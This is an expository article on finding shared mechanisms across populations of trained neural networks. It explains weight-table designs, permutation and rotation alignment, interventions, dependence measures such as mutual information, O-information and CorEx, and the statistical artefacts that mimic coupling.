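# Detecting shared mechanisms from parameters, neurons and features that vary together across trained neural networks

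## Populations of trained networks and what a shared mechanism would be

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Training again with a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples) produces a different network that usually does the task about as well. Researchers can collect many such networks and study what differs between them and which differences occur together. Differences sometimes occur together because of a computation that all the networks carry out. They can also do so because of chance, descent from the same earlier network, or the way someone arranged the data, and much of the work in this area is telling these cases apart.

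### A table of models and weights

A population of models is any set of trained networks or saved copies that one treats as a statistical sample. Listing every model's weights in the same order gives a table with one row per model and one column per weight.

In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) built two such tables. Each row of the larger one holds the parameters of a classifier that sorts Reddit posts into six classes of genuine and misleading content. Guan trained the classifiers on 35 successive time slices, with ten seeds per slice, which gives 350 rows. Each classifier has 2,816 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and six outputs. Including the constant terms (biases), each row has 1,024 × 2,817 + 6 × 1,025 = 2,890,758 entries.

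Two columns vary together when the number in one helps to predict the number in the other for the same row. In the simplest case, models with an unusually high value in one column tend to have an unusually high value in the other. The dependence can also be curved, or appear only when three columns are considered together, so there are several measures of it. A coupled group is a set of parameters, neurons or features that are statistically dependent on one another across a stated set of observations. Guan's larger table has about four trillion pairs of columns but only 350 rows, so a great many pairs will appear correlated by chance.

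The columns can also be neurons or features. A neuron, or hidden unit, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and passes the total through a nonlinear function. The result is its activation, which depends on the input. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron by its incoming weights, which determine which inputs activate it, and its outgoing weights, which determine its effect on later parts of the network. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents some property of the input, and it may be spread over many neurons.

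### What one row stands for

A correlation between two neurons means little until one knows what the rows are. There are three common designs, and they answer different questions.

If each model is one observation, the question is whether, when one part of the network ends up a certain way after training, another part ends up in a corresponding way. This is the only design in which the variation comes from the population of models, and it takes a lot of compute because each additional observation requires another training run. It is also the natural design for trained weights, which have one value per model whatever the input.

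Treating each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) of a single run as one observation can show which parts of that network changed at the same time. Each checkpoint develops from the previous one, so two weights that both drift upwards will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The analysis has to be repeated on other runs before it can show anything about other networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared runs of Pythia, a family of language models released for research on training. He followed nine seeds in each of four sizes through 16 checkpoints and measured attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. Heads that attend to the token just before the current one emerged at around 1,000 training steps, and a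 single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variance. The position of these heads in the network was much less regular than their timing.

If each input is one observation, the weights stay fixed and the columns hold activations. A correlation between two columns then measures how similarly two neurons respond to the same inputs. The neurons can be in different networks as long as both networks receive the same text. Gurnee and colleagues used this design to correlate neurons over 100 million tokens in five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different seeds. Using so many tokens makes each correlation very precise for the two networks compared, but the sample still contains only five networks.

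### Where the models come from

Training from new seeds gives the cleanest population, because the runs share no trained ancestor. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. That was a large undertaking for language models, but a table of their weights with one row per model still has only ten rows. Models of different sizes need separate tables because they have different numbers of weights. Small networks take less compute to train, and *Model Zoos* (2022) provides 50,360 of them, trained under systematically varied conditions to be studied as populations.

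Fine-tuning, which further trains an existing base model, produces far more models. *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) counts over one million public checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and more than 22,000 LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the weights, for the LLaMA family of language models alone. Fine-tuned models inherit the base model's numbering of units, which makes their columns much easier to compare, but they may also inherit its mechanisms. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a model's reliance on a misleading cue learned in its initial training. A mechanism shared by a thousand fine-tuned models may therefore have arisen only once, in their base model.

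Checkpoints from the same run are even more closely related. *Model Zoos* contains 3,844,360 saved states, about 76 for each network, so counting them as independent models would overstate the sample size by that factor.

### Why raw columns do not correspond

Suppose that the population consists of networks trained from new seeds. Nothing guarantees that column 1 in one row has the same role as column 1 in the next. A network with one input *x* and two hidden units is enough to show why:

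f(x) = v₁·σ(w₁x) + v₂·σ(w₂x)

Here σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. We can swap the two units, moving each one's incoming weight w and outgoing weight v along with it.

| | w₁ | w₂ | v₁ | v₂ | f(1) | f(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Units swapped | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The swap changes every weight column, but the function is the same for every x because only the order in which two terms are added has changed. In a population made half of original rows and half of swapped ones, w₁ and v₁ would have a correlation of +1, and w₁ and w₂ a correlation of −1, even though all the networks compute the same function.

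*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the general rule for reordering a layer's units without changing the network's function. The rule replaces the layer's weights W with PW, its biases b with Pb, and the next layer's weights V with VPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix. A layer of d units has d! orderings, and the orderings of different layers multiply, so a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions. Only the seed determines which version a run arrives at, so over many runs all hidden units in a layer have the same distribution of weights, and all pairs of those units have the same expected correlation. Adding more runs to the raw table therefore cannot single out one pair of units.

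The remedy is to align the units by scoring every unit of model A against every unit of model B and finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly. In the example, suppose the score for a pair of units is the product of their incoming weights plus the product of their outgoing weights. Pairing the units by number gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2. The crossed pairing gives 13 + 2 = 15, so the algorithm chooses it and undoes the swap.

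Ainsworth and colleagues match neurons between networks using either activations or weights. For activations, they collect each model's responses to the same inputs in matrices Z_A and Z_B and choose the permutation P that minimises ‖Z_A − PZ_B‖². They can solve this separately for each layer. Matching on weights needs no data, but the ordering chosen for one layer changes the matching scores in the next, and no efficient exact method is known for the joint problem. They therefore solve one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) point out in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* that, with this approach, a wrong match made early can spread to other layers. Matching a population also requires a common reference, and Guan matched the ten networks of each time slice to a synthetic average network.

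There is decent evidence that matching finds real correspondences between units. After matching the units of two image classifiers trained independently on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, Ainsworth and colleagues could interpolate between the networks' weights with no rise in error. On the much larger ImageNet, error still rose. The algorithm also pairs every unit, whether or not the paired units resemble each other, and choosing the best of many candidates makes them look more alike than they are.

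Sometimes two networks hold the same information along different directions, with no neuron-to-neuron correspondence, so reordering the neurons is not enough to align them. Researchers then look for a rotation. They minimise the same distance ‖Z_A − RZ_B‖², but let R be any orthogonal matrix. Orthogonal matrices are rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles, and they include permutations as a special case. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer networks without the nonlinear function σ, where one can transform the hidden layer by any invertible matrix and undo the transformation in the next layer, leaving the network's function unchanged. With σ applied to each unit separately, most of these transformations change the function, though reordering and some rescaling do not. After a rotation, each aligned column is a blend of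 neurons, so it supports no claim about any single neuron.

### Shared mechanisms

If the columns are comparable and a coupled group appears, we still need a criterion for whether it indicates a shared mechanism. A shared mechanism here means a computation that several networks carry out in the same way, so that the same intervention on it has the same effect in each.

An intervention changes something inside the network while it runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) lists typical interventions, such as setting a neuron to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler one, or copying an activation from one run into another. An ablation removes or replaces a part to measure its effect on the output. In an interchange intervention, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes it, researchers run the network on one input, record an internal value,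 and then run the network on a second input with the recorded value put in place. If the value represents a count of objects, for example, the output should be what the network would produce if the second input had the first input's count.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends this to pairs of networks. Some of the networks in the study read a series of object tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. Grant learns a rotation Q for each network that gathers the information relevant to behaviour into a few dimensions, marked by a mask D. The activity h_A of network A then replaces part of the activity h_B of network B:

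h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(1 − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

If A has read three objects and B has read seven, B should now continue as though it had read three. The score is the fraction of trials in which it does.

Similar behaviour is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Lubana and colleagues describe two image classifiers with equal accuracy, one relying on an object's shape and the other on the background. Randomising the backgrounds lowers only the second one's accuracy. They call two models mechanistically similar when the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. This test goes well beyond comparing accuracy, but it still does not examine the networks' internals. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, some based on sorting and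 some on counting. They turned these into 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate, which would look interchangeable if compared on accuracy alone.

Braun and colleagues show that networks can have similar internal representations but compute different functions, and can compute the same function with different representations. In one of their examples, the hidden layer arranges its items in the shape of an elephant and the network still solves its task perfectly. *Representation biases* (2025) likewise warns that a correlation between representations need not mean that the computations correspond. Model stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a learned map into another, is closer to a causal test, but Grant cites work in which networks trained on notably different tasks were stitched together successfully.

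Representations can still be useful evidence. Braun and colleagues also find that networks whose output must withstand random changes to their weights have far less freedom and have to use task-specific representations. Sun and Toneva used representational similarity to separate the sorting procedures from the counting ones almost completely, though they measured it across many variants of each network, which they made by intervening on parts irrelevant to the task.

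The definition relies on applying "the same intervention" to two networks, which presupposes an alignment between them. If the effects differ, either the mechanisms differ or the alignment is bad. The definition also leaves out properties that others might include. Trott lists five ways two circuits (sets of components that jointly perform some task) could correspond: what they do, where they are in the network, when they form in training, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. The definition used here requires only the first, and a matching activity pattern is not enough to establish it. Trott himself calls the attention patterns he measured necessary but not sufficient for showing what a head does.

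### Why one network is not enough

Most studies that reverse-engineer a circuit do so in a single trained model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, we typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, in another seed, or earlier in training. The analysis takes a lot of manual work, which Gurnee and colleagues say makes little sense if low-level details differ every time. They add that if mechanisms recur, researchers could build something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model.

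Researchers also hope to study small models in place of large ones. On a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives an object, Sun and Toneva found that Pythia models of different sizes were highly similar by their measure, while similarity between the Pythia and GPT-2 families averaged only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier circuit studies, done by hand, had found the same division. For this task, at least, an explanation of the 160-million-parameter Pythia would seem to apply to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia but not to GPT-2.

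Not everyone needs this kind of generality. Biderman and colleagues note that studying a phenomenon across seeds means treating the details of any one seed as noise. This makes sense for someone who wants to know what training tends to produce, but someone who has to vouch for a particular model may need to explain those details.

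## Measuring dependence and forming groups

Finding a coupled group involves measuring how strongly the columns of the table depend on each other, then using those measurements to sort the columns into groups. Every measure below treats the rows as repeated draws from some distribution, so what its value means depends on whether the rows are models, checkpoints or inputs.

### Two columns

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation:

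r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X · s_Y)

Here cov(X, Y) is the average product of the two columns' deviations from their means, and s_X and s_Y are their standard deviations. r lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can miss a curved relation completely. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X². X determines Y exactly, but r = 0 because Y is the same at X = −1 and X = 1.

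Mutual information does detect this relation. Its definition uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X, Y) is the joint entropy of the two columns, and I(X; Y) is zero only if the columns are independent. In the example, X determines Y, so H(X) and H(X, Y) are both 1.58 bits and I(X; Y) = H(Y) = 0.92 bits.

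Mutual information has no sign, so it is the same for correlations of +0.5 and −0.5. It also doesn't depend on what the variables' values mean. *Network information and connected correlations*, by Schneidman, Still and colleagues, tabulates several entropy-based measures for three bits, where the third is either the AND or the OR of the first two, and every measure is the same in both cases. Correlation and mutual information can also both be high for two columns that don't influence each other but depend on the same third variable.

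### Three or more columns

Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of variables:

TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Total correlation is zero only if all the variables are independent. It equals the sum I(X₂; X₁) + I(X₃; X₁, X₂) + …, where each term is the information a new variable shares with all the earlier ones.

A single total leaves open what kind of dependence produced it. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, separate two kinds. In redundancy, several variables carry the same information. In synergy, some information is available only from several variables together. Their measure, O-information, subtracts a second total from the first:

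DTC = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all the others)

Ω = TC − DTC

H(Xᵢ | all the others) is the uncertainty that remains about Xᵢ when all the other variables are known. The dual total correlation (DTC) is therefore the part of the joint entropy that is not unique to any single variable. A positive Ω means redundancy dominates, and a negative Ω means synergy does.

Two examples with three bits show the difference. In the first, all three bits are copies of a single fair bit. In the second, two bits are fair and independent, and the third is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1.

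| | Three copies | Two bits and their XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Possible configurations | 000, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Sum of separate entropies | 3 | 3 |
| Joint entropy | 1 | 2 |
| Mutual information of each pair | 1 | 0 |
| Total correlation | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Dual total correlation | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| O-information | +1 | −1 |

The zeros in the dual total correlation arise because any two of the bits determine the third in both cases. In the XOR case, every pair of bits is independent, so no method that starts from pairs will find the group.

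This can happen with trained weights. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by three weights in turn, f(x) = w₃w₂w₁x, and is trained to output a positive multiple of x. Training has to make the product of the weights positive, so either none or two of them are negative. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero, the four allowed sign patterns are equally common across seeds. Writing 1 for a negative weight and 0 for a positive one gives the XOR distribution. Comparing the signs two at a time would therefore show no dependence, even over thousands of seeds.

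For three variables, O-information equals I(X₁; X₃) + I(X₂; X₃) − I(X₁, X₂; X₃). It is negative when two variables together give more information about the third than the sum of what each gives separately. This is a weaker condition than the dependence existing only at the level of the triple. Schneidman and colleagues measure triple-level dependence by comparing the true distribution with the highest-entropy distribution that has the same pairwise tables. By their measure, the XOR's one bit of dependence is entirely at the level of the triple. The AND of two fair bits has an O-information of about −0.19, even though its pairwise tables determine the whole distribution.

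An O-information of zero is harder to interpret. O-information is always zero for two variables, and Rosas and colleagues prove that it adds across independent subsystems. Six bits made of three identical bits and an independent XOR triple therefore have an O-information of 1 − 1 = 0. Six bits made of three independent identical pairs also have an O-information of 0, and both systems have a total correlation of 3 bits and a dual total correlation of 3 bits. To distinguish the two systems, one has to compute these measures on smaller subsets of the bits.

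*Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information* (Jansma, 2023) shows that different systems can have all the same entropies, and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to extend mutual information to more than two variables. Jansma's alternative uses the log probabilities of individual configurations instead of averaging them, and it distinguishes AND from OR. It applies to binary variables, so one would first have to split continuous weights into two classes.

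### Continuous columns

Weights and activations are continuous, and the usual shortcut is to assume that they follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The entropy is then ½ log₂((2πe)ⁿ|Σ|), where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, the table of all covariances. Substituting this into the definition of total correlation cancels everything except the correlation matrix R:

TC = −½ log₂ |R|

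For two columns with correlation r, |R| = 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.5 gives a total correlation of −½ log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.21 bits. A correlation of 0.9 gives about 1.2 bits. For three columns whose pairwise correlations all equal r, |R| = (1 − r)²(1 + 2r). At r = 0.5, |R| = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the total correlation is 0.5 bits.

Gaussian variables can also be synergistic. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated and each has a correlation of 0.5 with X₃, as happens when X₃ is partly the sum of two independent causes. Then |R| = 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the total correlation is again 0.5 bits. The O-information is about −0.08 bits, compared with +0.12 bits when all three correlations are 0.5.

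However, the formula uses only pairwise correlations. These capture all the dependence in Gaussian data, but for the XOR bits the formula would give a total correlation of 0 instead of 1.

A different problem arises when one quantity determines another exactly, because the Gaussian formula goes to infinity as r approaches 1. Hu and Príncipe (2026), in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, found a similar problem in autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input from a compressed internal code. Without noise, the input determines the code, and the estimated dependence between them kept growing during training. They made the dependence measurable by adding a little Gaussian noise to the code, but the result then depends on the amount of noise. For a Gaussian signal of variance 1, noise of variance 10⁻⁴ gives about 6.6 bits of mutual information,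 and 10⁻⁵ gives about 8.3. Mutual information values for network activations are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the noise or rounding is the same.

### From a dependence matrix to groups

Researchers in genetics, finance and neuroscience have used correlation matrices to group variables for decades. In *Introduction to correlation networks*, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023) describe the typical workflow, which is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns, link the pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold, and look for densely linked communities. They regard thresholding as the most widespread method and say it has several problems.

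The groups depend on the correlation threshold. Suppose six columns form two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.5 within each block and 0.2 between blocks. A threshold of 0.1 gives one group of six, a threshold of 0.3 gives two groups of three, and a threshold of 0.6 gives no groups.

Hierarchical clustering postpones this choice. It starts with every column as its own group and a distance for each pair, such as 1 − |r|. It merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances from the merged group to the others (for instance, as the average over all pairs), and repeats until one group remains. In the example, the blocks form at a distance of 0.5 and merge at 0.8. The record of merges is a tree, and the long gap between 0.5 and 0.8 is a reason to cut it between those distances. But the procedure produces a tree for any data, including noise, and each cut places every column in exactly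 one group, so a neuron with two roles would be grouped by only one of them.

Principal component analysis allows overlap, since a column can contribute to more than one component. It finds the weighted combination of columns with the largest variance, then the combination with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If we first rescale every column to variance 1, these combinations are the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, and their variances are its eigenvalues, which add up to the number of columns. Without rescaling, a layer with large weights can dominate the leading components just because of its scale.

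The list of eigenvalues, or spectrum, gives a quick impression of how the dependence is organised:

| Correlations among six columns | Eigenvalues | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 within two blocks of three, 0 between them | 2, 2, then 0.5 four times | Two separate modules |
| 0.5 within the blocks, 0.2 between them | 2.6, 1.4, then 0.5 four times | Two modules and a global factor |
| 0.5 between all columns | 3.5, then 0.5 five times | One global factor |

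A module here is a set of columns that depend on each other but very little on the rest. A global factor is a single influence on nearly every column. Masuda and colleagues give the example of stock prices, where principal component analysis can pick out a market-wide trend. In a population of networks, longer training might be a global factor if it made all the weights larger. If a matrix has a slowly falling spectrum and no reordering of the columns makes it block-shaped, this suggests many overlapping influences and no clean modules.

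The components can differ from the modules. In the middle row of the table, the first component weights all six columns equally and the second is the difference between the two blocks, so neither matches a single block. In the top row, the two leading eigenvalues are equal, so any rotation of the two block directions gives an equally valid pair of components.

The eigenvalues also do not establish that blocks exist. For example, six columns could have angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and so on up to 150°, with the correlation between two columns equal to half the cosine of the angle between them. The eigenvalues are then 2 twice and 0.5 four times, the same as for two separate modules. But every column is related to its neighbours in the same way all round, so there is no natural place to divide them. To claim modules, one has to check in the eigenvectors or the matrix itself that the large entries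 fall into blocks.

### Correlation explanation

Both hierarchical clustering and principal components start from pairs. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, start from total correlation instead. Their method, CorEx, looks for a hidden factor Y such that the columns become as nearly independent as possible once one knows Y. The amount of dependence that Y accounts for is

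TC(X; Y) = TC(X) − TC(X | Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) − I(X; Y)

If Y is the copied bit in the three-copy example, the formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits, which is all of the total correlation. In the XOR example, setting Y equal to any one of the bits gives 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0. A two-valued factor that singles out the configuration 000 accounts for 0.12 bits. A four-valued factor can account for the whole bit, but only by recording the entire configuration, so it hardly explains the dependence. Ver Steeg and Galstyan say that the method preferentially stores the most redundant information in the data.

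With several factors, CorEx has to decide which columns belong to which factor while it is still working out what the factors are. The user chooses the number of factors and the number of values each can take, and the original algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Give every row a random probability for each value of each factor, and give every column i a random connection strength αᵢⱼ to each factor j.
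2. From these probabilities, estimate how often each factor value occurs, both overall and for each value of each column.
3. Compute the mutual information between every column and every factor.
4. Strengthen each column's connection to the factor with which it shares the most information, relative to its connections to the others.
5. Recalculate the factor probabilities for every row, using p(yⱼ | x) ∝ p(yⱼ) ∏ᵢ [p(yⱼ | xᵢ) / p(yⱼ)]^αᵢⱼ.
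6. Return to step 2 until the values stop changing.

The algorithm assigns each column to one factor. Running it again on the factors gives groups of groups. If the user asks for too many factors, some end up with no columns. The algorithm needs only tables that relate one column to one factor, not the joint distribution of all the columns, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of columns. It can settle on a local optimum, so it is worth running from several random starts.

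*Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation* (2022) explains that any such set of factors gives a lower bound on total correlation. Measuring how much each factor contributes to the bound lets us rank the groups and compare solutions with different numbers of factors.

CorEx has done well on data where the correct groups are known. Ver Steeg and Galstyan ran it on about ten thousand people's answers to a fifty-question personality survey, and it sorted the questions into exactly the five traits the survey's designers intended. None of the other methods they tried managed this, even though those methods were set to find five groups. CorEx was also the only method that kept recovering the groups in synthetic data as the number of columns grew. That test suited CorEx, however, because the data were generated by a tree of hidden factors and always had at least twice as many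 rows as columns. Guan's table of classifiers, by contrast, has more than 8,000 columns for every row.

Two of their other results affect how to interpret the groups. In DNA from 952 people, the factors matched sex and regions of ancestry. In posts from online newsgroups, some factors matched individual authors almost perfectly because those authors always signed off with the same long quotation. The dependence was real in both cases, but it came from descent or boilerplate text.

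Later versions of CorEx relax some of the original's restrictions. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (Kerby, White and Moon, 2024) describes Bio CorEx, which handles continuous columns and data with few rows, and Linear CorEx, which assumes Gaussian data. Linear CorEx also favours a block-shaped covariance matrix, so the blocks it finds are slightly weaker evidence that blocks exist. According to *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation* (2017), it estimated the covariance of stock returns from few observations better than leading alternatives. To form a group, Kerby and colleagues compute each factor's mutual information with every column and keep the columns above a threshold, so their groups still depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

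They also found that groups are harder to recover when a table mixes two populations with different groups. On synthetic data, linear CorEx scored 0.60 for recovering the groups in such a table, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 when they first divided the rows into clusters and analysed each cluster separately. If the two populations had the same average values, the clustering could not separate them and the score stayed at 0.61. Pooling models from different base models or training recipes carries the same risk.

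### Why large groups are hard to measure

A layer of 1,024 units has 523,776 pairs, about 178 million triples and about 46 billion groups of four. The total number of groups of all sizes grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of units. That is too many to check, so a search has to use a method like CorEx or build up from smaller groups.

Even for one chosen group, the number of rows needed rises steeply with its size. Twenty bits have about a million possible configurations. Suppose the bits are fair and independent, so their true total correlation is zero, and we have 350 models. At most 350 configurations can appear in the table, so the joint entropy estimated from their frequencies cannot exceed log₂ 350 ≈ 8.5 bits. The separate entropies still add up to almost 20 bits. The estimated total correlation is therefore at least 11 bits, entirely because there are too few rows.

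The Gaussian formula needs only the pairwise correlations, but it fails when there are at least as many columns as rows. The determinant of the estimated correlation matrix is then exactly zero, which makes the estimated total correlation infinite. Any analysis of more weights than models must therefore simplify the matrix first, for example by assuming a few hidden factors.

Such simplifications may remove the dependence a researcher is looking for. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) generated data with high-order structure and fitted models that contain only pairwise interactions. The fitted models reproduced the means and covariances to within about 1% on average, but they consistently underestimated synergy, and by more as the number of variables grew. Factor analysis lost more synergy when it used fewer factors. The paper also proves that O-information, which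 is negative when synergy dominates, is never negative in a tree-structured model, where each variable depends directly on at most one other. Fitting a tree therefore cannot reveal whether synergy dominates in the data.

Liardi and colleagues' central theorem shows that synergy increasingly outweighs redundancy, on average, as random systems grow. When a probability distribution over n bits is drawn uniformly at random, its average O-information falls without limit as n increases, by about 0.28 bits per added variable. They prove that it falls even faster for Gaussian variables with random covariance matrices. In simulations with eight Gaussian variables, they needed more than a thousand random draws to find one system dominated by redundancy.

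This result is easy to overinterpret. The formulas from Liardi and colleagues also imply that the total correlation of a random system of bits stays at about 0.6 bits however large the system gets. The O-information becomes very negative because each bit is slightly predictable from the exact configuration of all the others. Using that predictability would require knowing the probability of each of the 2ⁿ configurations, which would take far more models than any population contains. A trained network is also not a random draw from all possible distributions, and Liardi and colleagues say it is unknown whether large real systems lean towards synergy as strongly as random ones.

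The random covariance matrices in the Gaussian result have the same distribution, up to scale, as covariance matrices estimated from unrelated Gaussian columns with one more row than columns. By the result's formula, eight unrelated weights measured in nine models would give an average O-information of about −6.8 bits, although the true value is zero. A strongly negative estimate from a handful of seeds should therefore be expected from noise alone. A basic safeguard is to shuffle each column separately, which destroys any real dependence, and repeat the calculation.

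### Information over an ensemble of networks

All of these measures are used to find high dependence between parts of a network. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, instead take low mutual information across an ensemble as a sign that its networks have something in common. They measure how much one can tell about a network's settings from what it has learned. If one can tell nothing, networks with different settings have arrived at the same result, at least in the respect measured.

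Their networks have 500 units with fixed random connections and a small trained layer of ten units, and the task is to predict the next value of a chaotic signal. Each ensemble contains 100 combinations of settings θ, such as how strongly the input drives the units. For each network they compute F(V), the mutual information between the learned representation V and the hidden state that generates the signal. They compare it with F(X), a set of summary statistics of the untrained units' activity:

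Λ = 1 − I(θ; F(V) | ν) / I(θ; F(X) | ν)

The analysis removes the effects of ν, which stands for the input sequence and the initial values of the trained weights. Λ is 1 if the learned representation's score contains no information about the settings, and 0 if it contains as much as the untrained activity does.

Rajpal and Goodman estimate each information term by fitting a model that predicts the settings from the feature, then testing it on unseen sequences. More accurate predictions indicate more information, and a poor model can only underestimate it, so the result is a lower bound. They repeat the calculation with shuffled settings to find the estimate when the feature and settings are unrelated. The ratio of two lower bounds is not itself a bound, and they report that the choice of estimator changes the level of Λ but not its trend.

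During training, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96. With scrambled prediction targets it still rose to about 0.85, so a little under half of the increase did not depend on learning the task. Shared behaviour can evidently come from the training procedure as well as from the task. The networks in each ensemble were also closely related, with the same random connections and the same four sets of initial trained weights. F(V) is only a single score for how much information the representation carries about the hidden state, so a Λ near 1 does not establish a shared mechanism.

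## How coupling arises without a shared mechanism

Weights and neurons can vary together across models for reasons unrelated to what the models compute. Each cause produces a different kind of pattern and needs a different control.

### Chance

Suppose a table has 50 independently trained models as rows and 1,000 unrelated weights as columns, which gives 499,500 pairs of columns. If the columns are roughly Gaussian, the probability that any one pair has an absolute correlation above 0.5 is about 0.0002. We should therefore expect about 100 pairs to exceed 0.5, and the largest absolute correlation to be a little over 0.6.

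The problem is much worse with fewer models. With ten models, the number PolyPythias has at each size, the largest of the same 499,500 chance correlations would typically be about 0.97.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of even one false pair at 5%, we would accept only pairs with a p-value (the probability of a correlation at least this strong between unrelated columns) below 0.05 / 499,500, or about 10⁻⁷. With 50 models, this requires a correlation above 0.67, so many real but moderate correlations would be rejected.

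The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false pairs among those accepted to a chosen level q. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most k·q/m, and accepts every pair up to that rank. To illustrate the idea with a fixed cut-off, if 500 pairs exceed 0.5 and chance alone would produce about 100, roughly a fifth of the 500 are probably false.

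Adding rows greatly lowers the correlation cut-off. Guan's table of 350 classifiers has trillions of pairs, but the Bonferroni cut-off would still be only about 0.4 if all the rows were independent.

Chance can also make groups of weights appear coupled. After we subtract each column's mean, the rows for any 50 models can vary in at most 49 independent directions, so principal component analysis of the 1,000 weights will account for all of the variation with at most 49 components. If the weights are unrelated and have variance 1, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the 49 estimated eigenvalues have to add up to 1,000, and they will range from about 12 to 30.

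The control is to apply the components to models that were not used to find them. If the weights are unrelated, 49 directions out of 1,000 should capture about 4.9% of a new model's deviation from the mean. The new models should not share a base model with the old ones, because the shared base's weights could explain the match.

### Rescaling

Reordering a network's units can produce correlations of +1 or −1 between weights, as the earlier example with two units showed. Matching the units removes that problem, but networks that use the function σ from that example, which is called ReLU, have another symmetry. Doubling ReLU's input always doubles its output. We can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's function:

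v·σ(wx) = (v/c)·σ(cwx)

Here are four versions of a unit with no bias:

| c | w | v | log₂ w | log₂ v | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2.58 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.58 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.58 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.75 | 3 | −0.42 | 6 |

Across these four networks, log w and log v have a correlation of exactly −1. If the unit had many incoming weights, they would all be multiplied by the same c, so the logarithms of their sizes would have correlations of +1 with each other. A clustering method would find a very tight group, even though the networks differ only in the weights they use to compute the same function.

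We can remove this coupling by rescaling each unit's incoming weight vector to length 1 and multiplying its outgoing weights by the original length. Every row in the example then becomes w = 1 and v = 6, so neither weight varies across rows.

Training does not usually set c at random. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes the incoming and outgoing weights toward equal lengths. With wv = 6, w² + v² is smallest when both weights are about 2.45. If the unit's overall strength wv differs between models, weight decay will therefore make w and v rise and fall together. This correlation has the opposite sign from the one in the table, but it also gives no information about what the unit computes.

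### Choosing the best match

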